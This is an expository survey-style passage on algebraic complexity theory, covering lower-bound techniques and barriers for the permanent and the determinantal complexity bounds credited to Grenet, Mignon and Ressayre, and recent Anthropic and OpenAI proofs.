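The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all functions with these four properties. Strassen defined it, under mild conditions, for any objects that one can add, multiply and compare. By his duality theorem, for any two such objects a and b, either some function φ in the spectrum has φ(a) > φ(b), or for large k one can obtain $a^k$ from $2^{o(k)}$ copies of $b^k$, a number that grows more slowly than any exponential in k. The functions in the spectrum are therefore the only obstacles to converting large powers of b into large powers of a with so few copies.

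Avi Wigderson and Jeroen Zuiddam explain the theory in their survey *Asymptotic Spectra*, whose examples include channels and matrix multiplication. For matrix multiplication, the objects are tensors, which are three-dimensional arrays of numbers. One tensor describes the multiplication of two 2×2 matrices, and the largest value that any function in the spectrum takes on it is $2^\omega$. Since ω = 9/4, some function must take the value $2^{9/4}\approx 4.76$, but the explicit functions in the survey all give 4. The duality theorem guarantees that a function with the larger value exists but does not construct it.

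An either-or statement like this suits a proof by cases, because one can argue from the obstacle if it exists and from the efficient conversion if it doesn't. Fortnow does not say which objects Anthropic's variant compares, or whether its two cases arise in this way.

### Rank arguments

A rank argument assigns a matrix to every polynomial so that the matrix of a sum is the sum of the matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. So if every simple building block has a matrix of rank at most r, and the matrix of f has rank R, then any sum of building blocks that equals f has at least R/r terms.

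Suppose we want to write xyz as a combination of cubes of linear expressions. Take the matrix whose rows list the coefficients of the partial derivatives. The derivatives of xyz are yz, xz and xy, which are linearly independent, so the rank is 3. All derivatives of a cube ℓ³ are multiples of ℓ², so its matrix has rank at most 1. Therefore xyz needs at least three cubes. In fact it needs four, for example

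$$24xyz=(x+y+z)^3-(x+y-z)^3-(x-y+z)^3-(-x+y+z)^3 .$$

For the product of n variables, the same method with derivatives of order n/2 shows that the number of n-th powers grows exponentially.

Rank arguments also apply to approximation, because the limit of matrices of rank at most r has rank at most r. But this can also be a weakness. The earlier example x²y is a limit of combinations of two cubes, but an exact expression needs three:

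$$6x^2y=(x+y)^3-(x-y)^3-2y^3 .$$

No rank argument can prove that the third cube is necessary, since the argument would have to hold for the limit as well.

A more serious problem is that the rank is the same for the permanent and the determinant, so it cannot explain why the determinant has small circuits and the permanent does not. The permanent's partial derivatives of order k are the permanents of the smaller matrices left after deleting k rows and k columns. The determinant's are the determinants of the same matrices, up to sign. In both cases the derivatives are linearly independent, so the rank is $\binom{n}{k}^2$. For the 3×3 matrix and k = 1, both ranks are 9. A rank argument for the permanent must therefore use a different matrix or additional information. The matrix of second derivatives at a well-chosen point, the subject of the next section, does distinguish the two polynomials.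 Fortnow does not specify the matrix in Anthropic's proof.

### Diagonalization

Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. For example, a list might contain the sequences 010, 110 and 011. The first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and the third digit of the third form 011. Flipping each digit gives 100, which differs from every sequence on the list. Georg Cantor used this idea to show that no list contains all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

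In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns applied the idea to computation. Their argument uses a program D that receives the text of another program, runs that program on its own text for a limited number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can agree with D on every input. D itself needs somewhat more time than the limit, so programs can solve more problems when they have more time.

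We can combine this with a shortcut assumed for the sake of contradiction. Suppose we know from diagonalization that some problem can be solved in n⁸ steps but not in n², and we want to show that n⁴ steps are also more powerful than n². Assume instead that every problem solvable in n⁴ steps can also be solved in n². We pad the inputs of the first problem with zeros until they have length N = n². The computation then takes n⁸ = N⁴ steps, so by assumption N² = n⁴ steps are enough. Applying the assumption again, this time to the unpadded problem, reduces n⁴ steps to n², which contradicts what we know from diagonalization.

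This is a simple case of compression followed by diagonalization. In 2010, Ryan Williams used the same pattern in a much harder setting. He proved that polynomial-size circuits of a restricted type, called ACC, cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Williams assumed that they could, and used the circuits to describe long solutions briefly. He then checked these descriptions with an algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search, which would let nondeterministic computations run faster than a diagonalization theorem allows. The compression in the November papers may work quite differently.

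Arithmetic circuits over the real or complex numbers do not fit on a list, because they can contain any of uncountably many constants. One can count parameters instead. For example, the square

$$(px+qy)^2=p^2x^2+2pq\,xy+q^2y^2$$

depends on two numbers, but a polynomial ax² + bxy + cy² has three coefficients, so most such polynomials are not squares. Similarly, a circuit of size s contains at most about 2s constants, while a polynomial of degree n in n² variables can have exponentially many coefficients. Almost all polynomials therefore lack small circuits. To separate VP from VNP, however, one has to find such a polynomial inside VNP.

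An earlier link between diagonalization and Valiant's conjecture appears in proof complexity, which studies the length of proofs. In *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas*, Santhanam and Tzameret (2024) consider a system in which every proof is an arithmetic circuit. They construct an explicit sequence of logical formulas that have no polynomial-size proofs in this system if and only if VP ≠ VNP. Their argument combines diagonalization with a theorem of Joshua Grochow and Toniann Pitassi that lower bounds for these proofs imply lower bounds for arithmetic circuits. Since VP ≠ VNP is now a theorem, these formulas have no polynomial-size proofs in the system.

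### Natural proofs

A barrier result has the form "Technique X will not suffice to prove Y", as Gasarch puts it. The best known concerns Boolean circuits, which compute with bits instead of elements of a field. In *Natural Proofs*, first published in 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that existing lower bounds for such circuits relied on a property that distinguishes hard functions from easy ones. A function of n bits has a table of $2^n$ values. Razborov and Rudich called a property natural if it meets two conditions:

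- Constructivity: an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.
- Largeness: at least a fraction $2^{-O(n)}$ of all functions have the property.

A property is useful if no function with polynomial-size circuits has it. Razborov and Rudich proved that no natural property is useful, provided that strong pseudorandom functions exist. These are functions with small circuits that no algorithm can distinguish from random functions in less than about $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ steps, for some ε > 0. A natural and useful property would give an algorithm that distinguishes them faster than this, since a random function has the property with noticeable probability and a pseudorandom function never does.

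The assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. Recent algorithms have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logical problems take time exponential in n. This alone does not refute the assumption, because a problem can take much less than exponential time and still need $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ steps.

Diagonalization can avoid the barrier because it need not satisfy largeness. The program D above is hard because it simulates other programs and returns the opposite of their answers, so the argument for its hardness doesn't apply to a random function. Aaronson expects that diagonalization is how the November proofs evade the natural-proofs barrier. A theorem by Williams also suggests that largeness is the condition to give up, since it shows that proving lower bounds for NEXP against typical circuit classes is equivalent to finding a useful property that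 is constructive but not necessarily large.

### Algebraic natural proofs

Razborov and Rudich's theorem does not directly cover arithmetic circuits for low-degree polynomials, because it is unclear whether these circuits can produce anything like a pseudorandom function. In 2017, Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk proposed an algebraic version, as did Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf.

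In their framework, a list of coefficients replaces the table of values. Let N be the number of coefficients that a polynomial of the relevant kind can have. For example, a polynomial of degree 3 in the nine entries of a 3×3 matrix has N = 165 coefficients if all its terms have degree 3. The permanent has the value 1 in six of these places and 0 in the others. An algebraic natural proof is a nonzero polynomial D in N variables that has two properties:

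- D has a circuit of size polynomial in N.
- D gives 0 on the coefficients of every polynomial with small circuits.

If D is not 0 on the coefficients of f, then f has no small circuit.

A familiar example is the discriminant b² − 4ac of the polynomial ax² + bxy + cy². Over the complex numbers, it is 0 exactly when the polynomial is the square of a linear expression. The discriminant is 4 − 4 = 0 for x² + 2xy + y² and 1 for xy, so xy is not a square.

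The rank arguments above fit this framework. A matrix has rank at most r if and only if all its (r+1)×(r+1) submatrices have determinant 0, and determinants have small circuits. So if the matrix has size polynomial in N, one of these determinants can serve as D.

The barrier depends on whether the coefficient lists of easy polynomials form a hitting set, meaning that no nonzero polynomial D with a small circuit is zero on all of them. If they do, algebraic natural proofs of superpolynomial lower bounds are impossible. The question is open, and there is less evidence that they do than that pseudorandom functions exist. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk proved that the coefficient lists form a hitting set for several restricted classes of D.

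Later work gave evidence in both directions. In 2020, Prerona Chatterjee, Mrinal Kumar, C. Ramya, Ramprasad Saptharishi and Anamay Tengse showed that a suitable D exists for polynomials in VP and VNP with small integer coefficients. But Kumar, Ramya, Saptharishi and Tengse then proved that if the permanent requires circuits of exponential size, no D with polynomial-size circuits gives 0 on all of VNP. The November bounds are too weak to prove this assumption.

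A proof cannot avoid the algebraic barrier by giving up largeness, because any nonzero polynomial D is nonzero at almost every point. A suitable D must also exist if we put no limit on the size of its circuit. Over the complex numbers, the polynomials that circuits of a given size can approximate are exactly those whose coefficients satisfy a certain system of polynomial equations. Both papers prove that the permanent is not one of them when the size is polynomial, so its coefficients fail at least one of the equations, and the polynomial in that equation is a suitable D.

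The proofs may lack constructivity. If easy polynomials form a hitting set, every such D needs a circuit of more than polynomial size in N. This would not conflict with the new theorems, since a proof by diagonalization can show that the permanent is hard without writing down D. The theorems are also compatible with easy polynomials not forming a hitting set, in which case the algebraic barrier never existed.

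### Limits of rank methods

In *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity* (2018), Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that rank arguments can give only weak lower bounds on two quantities. The first is the number of d-th powers of linear expressions needed to write a polynomial of degree d. The second is the rank of a tensor, which is the analogous number for arrays.

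For cubes over the complex numbers, the idea is as follows. Suppose a rank argument assigns a matrix to every cubic polynomial in n variables, and cubes of linear expressions have matrices of rank at most r. The cube of $c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n$ then has a matrix M(c) whose entries are cubic polynomials in the numbers $c_1,\dots,c_n$. Near a point $c_0$ where the rank is largest, one can factor

$$M(c_0+t)=U(t)\,V(t),$$

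where U has at most r columns, V has at most r rows, and their entries are power series in $t_1,\dots,t_n$. Now look at the terms of degree 3 in t. They give M(t), which contains the matrix of every cubic monomial, up to constant factors.

Each of these terms multiplies a part of U by a part of V. The degrees of the two parts add up to 3, so one of them has degree 0 or 1. A part of degree 0 is a single matrix, and a part of degree 1 consists of n matrices, one for each variable. Since these matrices have at most r columns or at most r rows, each contributes rank at most r to the result. There are n + 1 of them for U and n + 1 for V, so the matrix of any cubic polynomial has rank at most 2(n + 1)r.

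So no rank argument can prove that a cubic polynomial in n variables needs more than 2(n + 1) cubes. For n = 100 the limit is 202, while almost all cubic polynomials need 1,717. For polynomials of fixed degree d, the limit is of order $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down, while almost all need on the order of $n^{d-1}$ powers. For three-dimensional tensors with n entries along each side, rank arguments cannot prove a lower bound above 8n.

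These limits concern sums of powers and tensor rank, and do not directly rule out a rank argument for general circuits. They were still discouraging, because Raz had shown that strong enough lower bounds for tensor rank would imply superpolynomial lower bounds for formulas, and rank arguments could not prove tensor rank bounds that strong.

The barrier also assumes that the rank argument proves the entire lower bound. In Anthropic's proof, the rank argument has to work in only one of two cases, and it may be able to use whatever distinguishes that case from the other. Diagonalization handles the other case and need not involve a matrix. Fortnow's outline is therefore consistent with the barrier, though it does not show exactly which of Efremenko and colleagues' assumptions the proof avoids.

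### Relativization

Diagonalization also has a barrier. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers one type of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP when all programs can use it, and another that makes them different. A proof relativizes if it still holds when every program can use the same oracle. Gasarch explains that such proofs cannot settle P versus NP, because their conclusion would have to hold with both oracles.

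Ordinary diagonalization relativizes because the program D only runs other programs and reverses their answers. If those programs consult an oracle, D can consult it too, and the rest of the argument does not change.

For arithmetic circuits, the natural counterpart of an oracle is an extra type of gate that computes some chosen polynomial in one step. Aaronson suspects there is an explanation of how the new proofs avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but does not yet know what it is. The first commenter on his post asked whether such a barrier exists.

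If the extra gate computes permanents, a circuit can compute the permanent in one step, and both November bounds fail. Their proofs must therefore use the fact that circuits can only add and multiply. But this does not show that there is a barrier to separating VP from VNP, because the gate would also make VNP more powerful. A barrier would require a gate that makes VP and VNP equal when the circuits of both classes can use it.

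If there is such a gate, some step of each proof must fail when circuits are allowed to use it. That step may be Valiant's theorem that the permanent is VNP-complete, if the proofs rely on it, because Valiant's construction translates additions and multiplications into parts of a matrix and has no translation for an arbitrary new gate. It could also be Anthropic's rank argument, because an unrestricted gate could produce a polynomial whose matrix has very high rank in a single step.

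## How large a determinant is needed to express the permanent?

For 2×2 matrices, changing the sign of one entry turns the permanent into a determinant. In 1913 George Pólya asked whether a fixed pattern of sign changes also works for larger matrices, and Gábor Szegő showed that no pattern works for matrices 3×3 or larger.

Suppose some pattern of sign changes to the entries turned the determinant into the permanent for every 3×3 matrix. The products for the three even permutations have a plus sign in the determinant, so the pattern's signs on the three entries of each product must multiply to +1. Together these products use each of the nine entries once, so all nine signs multiply to +1. The products for the three odd permutations also use each entry once, but they have a minus sign in the determinant. The signs in each of these products must therefore multiply to −1, so all nine signs multiply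 to (−1)³ = −1, a contradiction. A pattern for a larger matrix would yield one for 3×3 matrices, because we can put a 3×3 matrix in one corner, 1s on the rest of the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

From 3×3 on, sign changes are therefore not enough to express the permanent as a determinant, and the determinant needs a larger matrix. The smallest size that works for the n×n permanent is its determinantal complexity, written dc(perₙ).

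### Grenet's construction

In 2011 Bruno Grenet showed that the n×n permanent can be written as a determinant of size 2ⁿ − 1. The construction follows a calculation that goes through the matrix row by row and keeps one number for each set of columns already used. For the earlier matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the sets {1}, {2} and {3} have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 after the first row. After the second row, {1, 2} has 1·5 + 2·4 = 13, {1, 3} has 1·6 + 3·4 = 18, and {2, 3} has 2·6 + 3·5 = 27. The third row must use the column missing from each set, which gives 13·9 + 18·8 + 27·7 = 450.

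To write this as a determinant, let the matrix have rows (a, b, c), (p, q, r) and (x, y, z). Grenet's matrix has one row and one column for the start of the calculation and one for each of the sets {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, in this order:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
0&-a&-b&-c&0&0&0\\
0&1&0&0&-q&-r&0\\
0&0&1&0&-p&0&-r\\
0&0&0&1&0&-p&-q\\
z&0&0&0&1&0&0\\
y&0&0&0&0&1&0\\
x&0&0&0&0&0&1
\end{pmatrix}$$

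Its determinant is a signed sum over the ways to cover a graph with disjoint cycles, as in the conversion of branching programs. The start has no loop, so every cover contains a longer cycle through it, such as start → {1} → {1, 2} → start. The sets outside this cycle can only be covered by their own loops, which have weight 1. The cycle has length 3, so its product, (−a)(−q)z = aqz, gets a plus sign. The six possible cycles through the start give the six products of the permanent.

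The same construction works for every n. It has one vertex for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 sets of columns other than the empty set and the full set, plus the start, so the determinant has size 2ⁿ − 1. That is 15 for n = 4 and 1,023 for n = 10. Every cycle through the start has n steps, and the minus signs on n − 1 of them cancel the sign of the cycle.

### Why the 3×3 permanent needs size 7

In *A lower bound for the determinantal complexity of a hypersurface*, Alper, Bogart and Velasco (2015) proved that the smallest determinant expressing the 3 × 3 permanent over the complex numbers has size 7. Their proof uses a polynomial's singular points, the zeros where all its partial derivatives also vanish. The codimension of a set of points is the number of variables minus the dimension of the set. They showed that if a homogeneous polynomial has degree above 2 and its singular points have codimension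 at least 5, then its determinantal complexity is at least one more than that codimension.

To see why, suppose that f is the determinant of an m×m matrix M(x) of affine expressions. Matrices of rank at most m − 2 have codimension 4 among all m×m matrices. The points x where M(x) has such a low rank therefore have codimension at most 4, if there are any. They are all singular points of f, since the derivatives of a determinant are built from its (m−1)×(m−1) subdeterminants, which vanish there. So if the singular points have codimension at least 5, no such points exist. At x = 0 the polynomial f is 0, so M(0) has rank exactly m − 1, and constant row and column operations bring M into the form

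$$M(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\ell & b\\ c & I+D\end{pmatrix},$$

where ℓ, the row b, the column c and the square matrix D consist of linear expressions without constant terms. Since f has no terms of degree 1, ℓ must be 0. Since it has no terms of degree 2, the product bc = b₁c₁ + … + bₘ₋₁cₘ₋₁ must be 0 as well. Every term of the determinant now contains some $b_i$ and some $c_j$, so f has a singular point wherever all of them vanish.

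At most m − 1 of the 2(m − 1) expressions $b_i$ and $c_j$ are independent, because the vectors (b(x), c(x)) form a linear space on which the quadratic form b₁c₁ + … + bₘ₋₁cₘ₋₁ is always 0, and such a space has at most half the full dimension. The singular points therefore have codimension at most m − 1, which proves the theorem.

For the 3×3 permanent, the partial derivatives are the nine 2×2 permanents. They all vanish only if the nonzero entries lie in one row, in one column, or in a 2×2 block with permanent 0. Each of these families has dimension 3, so the set of singular points has codimension 9 − 3 = 6. By the theorem, a determinant that expresses the 3×3 permanent must therefore have size at least 7. The theorem does not apply to the 3×3 determinant, because its singular points are the matrices of rank at most 1, which have codimension only 4.

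For larger n, the theorem gives only a weak lower bound. Any matrix with two zero rows is a singular point of the permanent, so the codimension of the singular locus is at most 2n and the lower bound is at most 2n + 1. For n = 4, the lower bound is 9, while Grenet's upper bound is 15.

In November 2026, Sheshadri (2026) closed this gap over the complex numbers in *The determinantal complexity of the 4 × 4 permanent is 15*. The proof starts from the same form of the matrix. Let K be the space on which all $b_i$ and $c_j$ vanish, and let ρ be the rank of the permanent's matrix of second derivatives at a typical point of K. Then the size m is at least 17 − dim K + ρ/2. If m were 14, this inequality would leave nine types of K, up to symmetry and a limiting process. Sheshadri excludes each one with the help of exact computer calculations. In the hardest type, K consists of the matrices that are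 zero outside one given row. Here dim K is 4 and ρ is 0, so the inequality gives only m ≥ 13.

### Mignon and Ressayre's quadratic bound

A determinant of size m has degree at most m, so dc(perₙ) is at least n. Joachim von zur Gathen improved this to about 1.07n in 1987 by comparing singular points, and others soon raised the factor to √2. Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved the first quadratic bound in 2004. In characteristic 0,

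$$\mathrm{dc}(\mathrm{per}_n)\ \ge\ \frac{n^2}{2}.$$

Their proof compares Hessians. The Hessian of a polynomial at a point is the matrix of its second partial derivatives there.

Suppose perₙ(x) = det M(x), where M(x) is an m×m matrix of affine expressions in the n² entries of x. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the permanent at a point P is

$$J^{\mathsf T}HJ,$$

where H is the Hessian of the m×m determinant at M(P) and the constant matrix J contains the coefficients of the variables in M. Multiplying H by other matrices cannot raise its rank. So if P is a zero of the permanent, the rank of the permanent's Hessian at P is at most the largest rank that the determinant's Hessian has at any zero.

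For the determinant this rank is at most 2m. Consider a matrix B of rank m − 1. Invertible constant row and column operations do not affect the rank of the Hessian, so we can take B to be the diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1, …, 1. The terms of degree 2 in det(B + Y) are then

$$y_{1,1}(y_{2,2}+\dots+y_{m,m})-y_{1,2}y_{2,1}-\dots-y_{1,m}y_{m,1}.$$

If B has rank m − 1, the terms of degree 2 form a sum of m products of two expressions. These expressions are all independent, so each product adds 2 to the rank. If B has rank m − 2, the degree-2 part is only y₁,₁y₂,₂ − y₁,₂y₂,₁, which has rank 4. For lower ranks of B, there are no terms of degree 2.

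The permanent behaves differently. Let P be the n×n matrix whose entries are all 1, except for 1 − n in the top left corner. Expanding along the first row gives

$$\mathrm{per}(P)=(1-n)(n-1)!+(n-1)(n-1)!=0.$$

The second derivative with respect to $a_{i,j}$ and $a_{k,l}$ is 0 if the two entries share a row or a column. Otherwise it is the permanent of what remains of P after deleting both rows and both columns. This is (n−2)! if the deletion removes the top left corner, and

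$$(n-3)!\,\big((1-n)+(n-3)\big)=-2\,(n-3)!$$

if it does not. After division by (n−3)!, the nonzero entries of the Hessian are n − 2 and −2. For n = 3, P has the rows (−2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the nonzero entries are 1 and −2.

This n²×n² matrix is invertible for n ≥ 3. Suppose it sends some array of numbers $z_{i,j}$ to 0. The equations that belong to the first row of P imply that, in every column of the array, the numbers below the first row add up to 0. By symmetry, in every row, the numbers to the right of the first column add up to 0. Using this, the other equations become

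$$2z_{i,j}=(n-2)\,(z_{1,1}-z_{1,j}-z_{i,1})\qquad\text{for } i,j\ge 2.$$

Adding these up over j gives $z_{i,1}=z_{1,1}$ for every i ≥ 2. These entries also add up to 0, so they are all 0, and so is $z_{1,1}$. The same holds for the first row, and then, by the displayed equation, all the other entries are 0 too. The Hessian therefore has rank n², so n² ≤ 2m.

The Hessian of the n×n determinant has rank at most 2n wherever the determinant is zero, so the same argument can't give a lower bound above n for the determinant itself, which needs only size n. For the permanent, it gives lower bounds of 5 when n = 3 and 8 when n = 4, while the true values are 7 and 15.

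### Why Hessians cannot do better

A Hessian has one row for each variable of the polynomial. The permanent has n² variables, so no choice of the point P can give a rank above n² or a bound above n²/2. *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2026) points out that this bound, though large compared with the degree n, does not exceed the number of variables.

Quadratic polynomials also show that a proof using only the permanent's first and second derivatives at a single zero cannot give a lower bound above about n²/2. Kumar and Volk (2020), in *A Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity*, credit Mignon and Ressayre with the theorem that a quadratic polynomial of rank r has determinantal complexity (r + 1)/2, rounded up. For example, y₁z₁ + … + yₖzₖ has rank 2k and is, up to sign, the determinant of the matrix of size k + 1 with first row (0, y₁, …, yₖ), first column (0, z₁, …,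 zₖ) and 1s on the rest of the diagonal. For any zero of the permanent, some quadratic polynomial has the same first and second derivatives at that point, and its determinantal complexity is at most about n²/2.

Over the real numbers, the signs of the second-order terms provide some extra information. Akihiro Yabe proved in 2015 that a real determinant for the permanent must have size at least (n − 1)² + 1, about twice the earlier bound. One can obtain this from the same matrix P. Any real quadratic form is a sum of positive and negative squares, and a linear substitution cannot increase the number of either kind. A product such as y₁,₂y₂,₁ equals

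$$\Big(\frac{y_{1,2}+y_{2,1}}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{y_{1,2}-y_{2,1}}{2}\Big)^2,$$

so the Hessian of the determinant contributes at most m squares of each kind. The permanent's Hessian at P has 2n − 2 positive squares and (n − 1)² + 1 negative ones, so m must be at least (n − 1)² + 1. Over the complex numbers this argument fails because −y² is the square of iy.

In 2010, Jin-Yi Cai, Xi Chen and Dong Li extended the quadratic bound to every characteristic other than 2. In 2013, Joseph Landsberg, Laurent Manivel and Ressayre proved a lower bound of n²/2 on the size needed when the permanent only has to be a limit of determinants. *Determinant boundaries and gaps in determinantal complexity* (2026) explains that some polynomials are limits of determinants smaller than any that express them exactly.

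### OpenAI's cubic bound

The exponent 2 stood until the autumn of 2026. An OpenAI preprint dated September 24, *A cubic lower bound for border determinantal complexity of the permanent*, proved that over the complex numbers

$$\mathrm{dc}(\mathrm{per}_n)=\Omega(n^3),$$

even for limits of determinants. It is family 108 in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the company's results as of October 7. Sheshadri (2026), in *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic, for Pfaffian representations*, describes the proof and its constants.

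Like Strassen's bound for circuits, the proof counts solutions of equations. Let f be a homogeneous polynomial of degree d in N variables with no singular points except x = 0. Choose N − 2 directions at random and look for zeros of f at which the derivatives in all these directions vanish too, treating multiples of a point as the same point. By Bézout's theorem there are

$$d(d-1)^{N-2}$$

such points, counted with multiplicity. For N = 3, the equation f = 0 describes a curve in the plane, and the count is the number of its tangent lines through a chosen point. A circle has degree 2 and two such tangents.

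Now suppose that f is the determinant of an m×m matrix M(x). At each of these points M(x) has rank m − 1, since f would otherwise have a singular point there. So there are vectors u and v, unique up to scaling, with M(x)v = 0 and uᵀM(x) = 0. Up to a nonzero factor, the derivative of det M in a direction w is uᵀM_w v, where M_w is the derivative of M in that direction, a constant matrix. Every point in the count therefore gives a solution (x, u, v) of

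$$M(x)v=0,\qquad u^{\mathsf T}M(x)=0,\qquad u^{\mathsf T}M_wv=0\ \text{ for the } N-2 \text{ directions } w.$$

Each equation has degree at most 1 in each of x, u and v, and a version of Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions. The result is

$$d(d-1)^{N-2}\ \le\ 2^{N-2}\binom{2m-1}{N-1},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{(N-1)(d-1)}{4e},$$

where e ≈ 2.718 is Euler's number. Strassen's count allows a circuit with s multiplications up to $2^s$ solutions, so only the logarithm of the degree appears in his bound. Here the number of solutions grows at most like a power of m, with an exponent of N − 1. Taking the (N − 1)-st root leaves the degree itself.

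Sheshadri had already used such a count for sums of powers in a June 2026 preprint. For the sum of the N-th powers of N variables, it gives a lower bound of (N − 1)²/(4e), while the Hessian method gives at most N/2.

The permanent has many singular points, so the count does not apply to it directly. Replacing its variables with linear expressions in fewer variables can remove these points and cannot increase determinantal complexity. But the singular points have codimension about 2n, so a random substitution avoids them only if at most about 2n variables remain. With N ≈ 2n and d = n, the bound would again be quadratic.

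OpenAI's proof keeps far more variables by taking the coefficient of $s^qt^q$, for a suitable q, in a permanent whose entries contain two extra variables s and t. It writes this coefficient as a slightly larger permanent, using factorials as weights. The proof must then show that all derivatives of the coefficient vanish together at few points, which it does by passing to characteristic 2, where determinants can replace permanents.

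With k about n/11, this yields a polynomial with no singular points other than 0, of degree at least k/3 in about k²/100 variables. Its degree times its number of variables is of order n³. With Sheshadri's constants, the bound is about n³/(1.2·10⁷) for n ≥ 1,408. It exceeds Mignon and Ressayre's n²/2 only when n is above about 6 million.

The factorial weights do not work in characteristic p, where p! and all later factorials are 0. In October, Sheshadri replaced them for odd p with a construction that writes a k×k determinant as a permanent of size (5p − 4)k. It gives each cycle of a permutation one of p − 1 colors, so a permutation with j cycles appears $(p-1)^j$ times, which equals $(-1)^j$ in characteristic p. Up to an overall sign, this is the sign of the permutation. The resulting bound is again cubic, but its constant factor shrinks roughly like 1/p³.

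Cubic order is also the most this method can give. In *Conormal Lower Bounds for Determinantal Complexity* (2026), Sheshadri proved that arguments of this type cannot give a lower bound above a constant times dN for a polynomial of degree d in N variables. For the permanent, dN = n·n² = n³. The limit follows from the sum of the d-th powers of N variables. This polynomial has no singular points except 0, so its count $d(d-1)^{N-2}$ is the largest possible for this degree and number of variables. A formula with on the order of dN steps computes it and converts into a determinant of about the same size, so a large count alone cannot imply a determinantal complexity above this order.

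### What the circuit bound implies for determinants

The November proofs do not study determinants of affine expressions directly. They give a lower bound for all circuits, and a small determinant would yield a small circuit. Suppose the n×n permanent is the determinant of an m×m matrix of affine expressions, so that m ≥ n. Computing the entries and then applying Berkowitz's algorithm takes on the order of m²n² + m⁴ operations. Since n ≤ m, this gives a circuit for the permanent of size at most Cm⁴, where C is a constant. By Anthropic's theorem,

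$$Cm^4\ \ge\ 2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for all large n. Taking logarithms and dividing by 4 gives

$$\log m\ \ge\ \frac{c}{4}(\log n)^{4/3}-\frac{\log C}{4}.$$

The last term does not grow with n, so m is at least $2^{c'(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for all large n and any constant c′ below c/4. Aaronson lists this as an immediate implication, in the form that m must be exp(Ω(log^{4/3} n)). OpenAI's theorem gives the same bound with exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds hold in every characteristic other than 2 and prove the determinant form of Valiant's conjecture, but they do not rule out determinants of quasi-polynomial size.

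The transfer keeps the exponent 4/3 but divides the constant $c$ by 4, because the determinant circuit has size $m^4$. A circuit of size $m^\kappa$ with $\kappa < 4$ would divide $c$ by only $\kappa$.

For very large n the new bound exceeds the cubic one, but the constant has a strong effect on where this happens. Ignoring constant factors in front, the bound passes n³ when (c/4)(log n)^{1/3} is above 3, which means

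$$\log n\ >\ \Big(\frac{12}{c}\Big)^3 .$$

For the illustrative value c = 1, the right side is 1,728. Including the small factor in the cubic bound moves the crossing to about n = 2¹⁷⁰⁵, a number with 514 digits. The cubic bound is larger for n between 6 million and this crossing. The crossing would be near 2¹³⁸⁰⁰ with c = 1/2, and near 2²⁰⁷⁰⁰ with OpenAI's exponent 5/4 and c = 1.

### Determinants that respect the permanent's symmetries

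Exponential lower bounds are known for representations that respect symmetries of the permanent. The permanent of a matrix does not change if we permute its rows or columns, transpose it, or multiply its rows and columns by factors whose overall product is 1. A representation per(A) = det M(A) respects such a symmetry if applying the symmetry to A has the same effect as multiplying M(A) on the left and right by constant invertible matrices, possibly after transposing M(A).

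Grenet's construction respects the symmetries of the columns of A. Permuting the columns permutes the sets of columns, so it only rearranges the rows and columns of Grenet's matrix. Multiplying the columns by constants whose product is 1 only rescales the rows and columns of Grenet's matrix. But the construction uses the rows of A in a fixed order and does not respect their symmetries. In the 7×7 matrix above, a occurs once and p occurs twice, in different rows and columns, so the matrix of coefficients of a has rank 1 and that of p has rank 2. Multiplying by invertible matrices or transposing preserves these ranks, so neither can have the same effect as exchanging the first two rows of A.

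Landsberg and Ressayre proved that 2ⁿ − 1 is the smallest possible size for representations that respect this half of the symmetries. If a representation has to respect all of them, the smallest size is

$$\binom{2n}{n}-1,$$

as Ikenmeyer and Landsberg (2016) report in *On the complexity of the permanent in various computational models*. This is 19 for n = 3, 69 for n = 4, and close to 4ⁿ up to a factor of order √n. Symmetry alone does not force exponential size, because the m×m determinant is a representation of itself of size m that respects all its own symmetries.

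If one could make every representation symmetric with only a polynomial increase in size, dc(perₙ) would be exponential, but nobody has shown how to do this. The exact values dc(per₃) = 7 and dc(per₄) = 15 fit the stronger guess that Grenet's construction is always optimal, even without a symmetry condition.

Curticapean's faster method for the permanent refutes that guess for large n. Its branching program has size $2^{0.999994n}$, up to a polynomial factor, and therefore converts into a determinant that is eventually smaller than 2ⁿ − 1. By Landsberg and Ressayre's theorem, this determinant can respect neither the row symmetries nor the column symmetries. Breaking symmetry therefore allows a smaller determinant, although the known saving is tiny and the size is still exponential. Grenet's construction stops being optimal at some n ≥ 5, but the existing bounds do not determine which n.

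## What follows for formulas, branching programs and shallow circuits?

An arithmetic formula is a circuit that never reuses a result, so every lower bound for circuits also holds for formulas. Anthropic's theorem therefore implies that a formula for the n×n permanent has at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ steps for all large n, with the same constant c as for circuits.

A branching program with m vertices has at most m² edges, each labelled with an expression of at most about n² terms, so it converts into a circuit with on the order of m²n² steps. The factor n² is negligible next to the circuit lower bound, so m must be at least $2^{c'(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for any c′ below c/2 and large enough n. The argument through determinants in the previous section gives only c/4 in place of c/2.

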